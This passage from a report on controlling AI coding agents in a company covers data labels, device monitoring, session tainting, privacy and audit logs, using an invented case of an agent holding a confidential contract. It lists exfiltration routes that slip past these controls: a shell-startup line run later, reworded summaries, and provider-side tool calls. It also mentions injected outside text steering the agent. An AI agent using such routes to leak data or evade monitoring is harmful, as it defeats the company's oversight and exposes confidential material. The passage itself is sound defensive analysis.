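Here $R(\ell)$ is the set of people who may read data with that label, $A(\ell)$ the agents that may handle it, $P(a)$ the programs the agent may use to send data, and $D(\ell)$ the approved destinations. If Daniel's agent uses Git to upload a confidential contract to a public project, the first three conditions may hold, but the last fails. The same agent could send unlabelled code to that project.

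A company may trust an employee to send a contract to a customer's lawyer but not want an agent to do it, so its data rules have to distinguish between the two. Software on the laptop can tell them apart by tracing which program started which, since anything the agent starts descends from the agent's own process. This method fails if the agent leaves behind a command that another program runs later, such as a line in a shell's startup file.

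Giving the agent its own identity in the company's login system is a sturdier solution for company services. Microsoft says it now offers controls that restrict a risky agent while the employee keeps their own access, which is much better than cutting off the whole laptop. But a separate login identity can't protect a file already on the disk if the operating system still treats the agent as Daniel.

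The destination has to mean the recipient, such as a particular GitHub project, and not just the domain.

The label is the hardest fact to obtain when the agent sends data, because text copied out of a file doesn't carry the file's label. The software could instead mark the agent's session as confidential once the agent opens a confidential file, then apply that label to everything the session sends. This is a crude form of the tracking in FIDES, and it works on reworded text because it doesn't examine the words.

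The table applies this to an invented case. Daniel's agent reads a contract labelled Confidential, and the company allows Confidential material to go only to its AI provider and its internal file store. The company's endpoint protection allows the programs and sites that developers normally use.

| What the agent tries next | Data rules alone | Device protection alone | Both, with the session marked | What still escapes |
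|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the contract to the internal store | Allow | Allow | Allow, and record which agent did it | Employees with too much access to the store can read it |
| Upload the contract to a public GitHub project | Block, if DLP inspects that route | Allow, because Git and GitHub are routine | Block | The same file, if nobody has labelled it |
| Send a reworded summary to an outside site with a shell command | Miss, because the text has no label or known pattern | Block only if the site or command looks suspicious | Block | Text from a script that another program runs later |
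| Have a tool on the AI provider's servers send the text | Miss, unless the provider applies the rules | Miss, because the laptop has only its usual connection to the provider | Block only if the provider lets the company inspect the call | Any call that the company can't inspect |

The combination helps most with the public upload and the reworded summary. It adds almost nothing in the last row, because the transfer happens where neither the laptop's controls nor the company's data rules can stop it. Anthropic's inspection feature could help there, and so could a gateway for tools that the company connects itself.

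The AI provider also receives the contract as soon as the agent reads it, before any of the four attempts. If the provider isn't an approved destination for confidential data, the check has to stop the agent from opening the file, because checking only uploads would be too late.

The five facts don't include whether a stranger's text is influencing the agent. Following David C's advice to limit a model's privileges while it processes a stranger's text would cover this case. On Daniel's laptop, an agent that had just read an unknown web page would lose access to the contract until it started a new session.

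### False alarms and blocked work

Joining the two kinds of control can reduce false alarms. The filter in the earlier calculation produced about 1,000 false alarms a day. If only 2% of the calls came from sessions that had read confidential files, and the filter checked only those calls, it would produce about 20 a day. A person could investigate them in under two hours at five minutes each.

The saving depends on good labels, because the filter would miss a theft of unlabelled data. A company might therefore keep a looser check on that data, perhaps only for passwords and keys.

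Marking whole sessions also stops some legitimate work. Once Daniel's agent has read the contract, it can't publish even an unrelated code fix until he starts a new session. This rule is tolerable if few coding tasks need confidential files, but if most do, Daniel will often have to ask for exceptions. The agent may also have saved notes about the contract in an unlabelled file. Those notes would need the same label as the contract, or the next session could read and publish them without triggering the rule.

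### Employee privacy

To inspect an agent's prompts and tool calls, a company has to read much of what its employees type. Daniel might ask the agent about a medical appointment or a complaint about his manager, and the check can't identify private prompts in advance. Purview also stores prompts and the AI's answers in employees' mailboxes, where authorised staff can search them during a legal investigation.

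According to Microsoft, Purview can replace user names with pseudonyms in some of its risk reports and limit who may read them. This protects Daniel from casual curiosity, but a prompt about a named manager may still identify him. A less intrusive arrangement would keep basic records for every session, such as the files opened and the destinations contacted, and the full text only for sessions that handled labelled data. But the company would then have less evidence if a leak came from an unlabelled file.

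### Devices the company doesn't manage

None of the laptop controls works on a contractor's own computer. The company can limit access to its files to managed, compliant devices, which keeps the data off unmanaged machines. It can also give the contractor a cloud PC, a Windows computer that runs on Microsoft's servers. Mhungu reports that Microsoft released a version of this service for agents on June 1, 2026.

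Intune offers a partial solution on phones. It can limit copying, pasting and saving in supported AI apps, even on a phone the company hasn't enrolled. The app's maker has to build in the support, so administrators need to check that each app is on Microsoft's list.

An employee can still photograph a screen or type a figure from memory into a personal AI account. Software on company laptops can't prevent that, but the company can reduce the temptation by providing an approved tool that does the job well.

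### Records that can reconstruct a leak

After a suspected leak, an investigator needs to find out which session read the data, what the agent did next, which program sent the data, and who received it. No single record in the table below shows all four.

| Record | What it can show | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Purview's audit log | Prompts, answers, tool use, and Microsoft 365 files with their labels | A copy of the file already on the laptop |
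| Defender's records | The agent, user and device, with related programs, files and connections | What the text meant |
| Anthropic's Compliance API | Transcripts of Claude Code sessions | Local hooks and settings, and work by other companies' models |
| The receiving service's log | The account or project that received the data | The agent session that sent it |

Cloud Wars reports that Microsoft extended Purview's audit coverage to Copilot CLI, Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw in 2026. *Securing Claude Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes gaps in Anthropic's transcripts. These gaps matter because a changed hook or setting on the laptop can alter what an agent does without appearing in the conversation.

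The investigator needs a shared field, ideally a session number, to join these records. Times and user names are a weak substitute when Daniel has three agents running at once, and Defender's inventory may list all three as one agent. Session numbers would also let the investigator tell Daniel's own uploads from the agents'.

The company also has to keep the records long enough. The 90 days of built-in storage in Microsoft Defender, in preview since November, may be too short when researchers disclose a flaw late. Cato published ReLeak 127 days after the earliest date it gives for reporting the flaws to Microsoft. By then, a company relying on the 90-day storage would have lost about the first five weeks of mail and file records from that period.

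Even complete records may not settle whether the agent did anything wrong. Token points out that activity logs can show that an agent opened a file, but not whether it had a good reason to. To judge that, the investigator has to compare the agent's actions with what Daniel asked it to do, and the answer may be in prompts that were deleted under a privacy rule.
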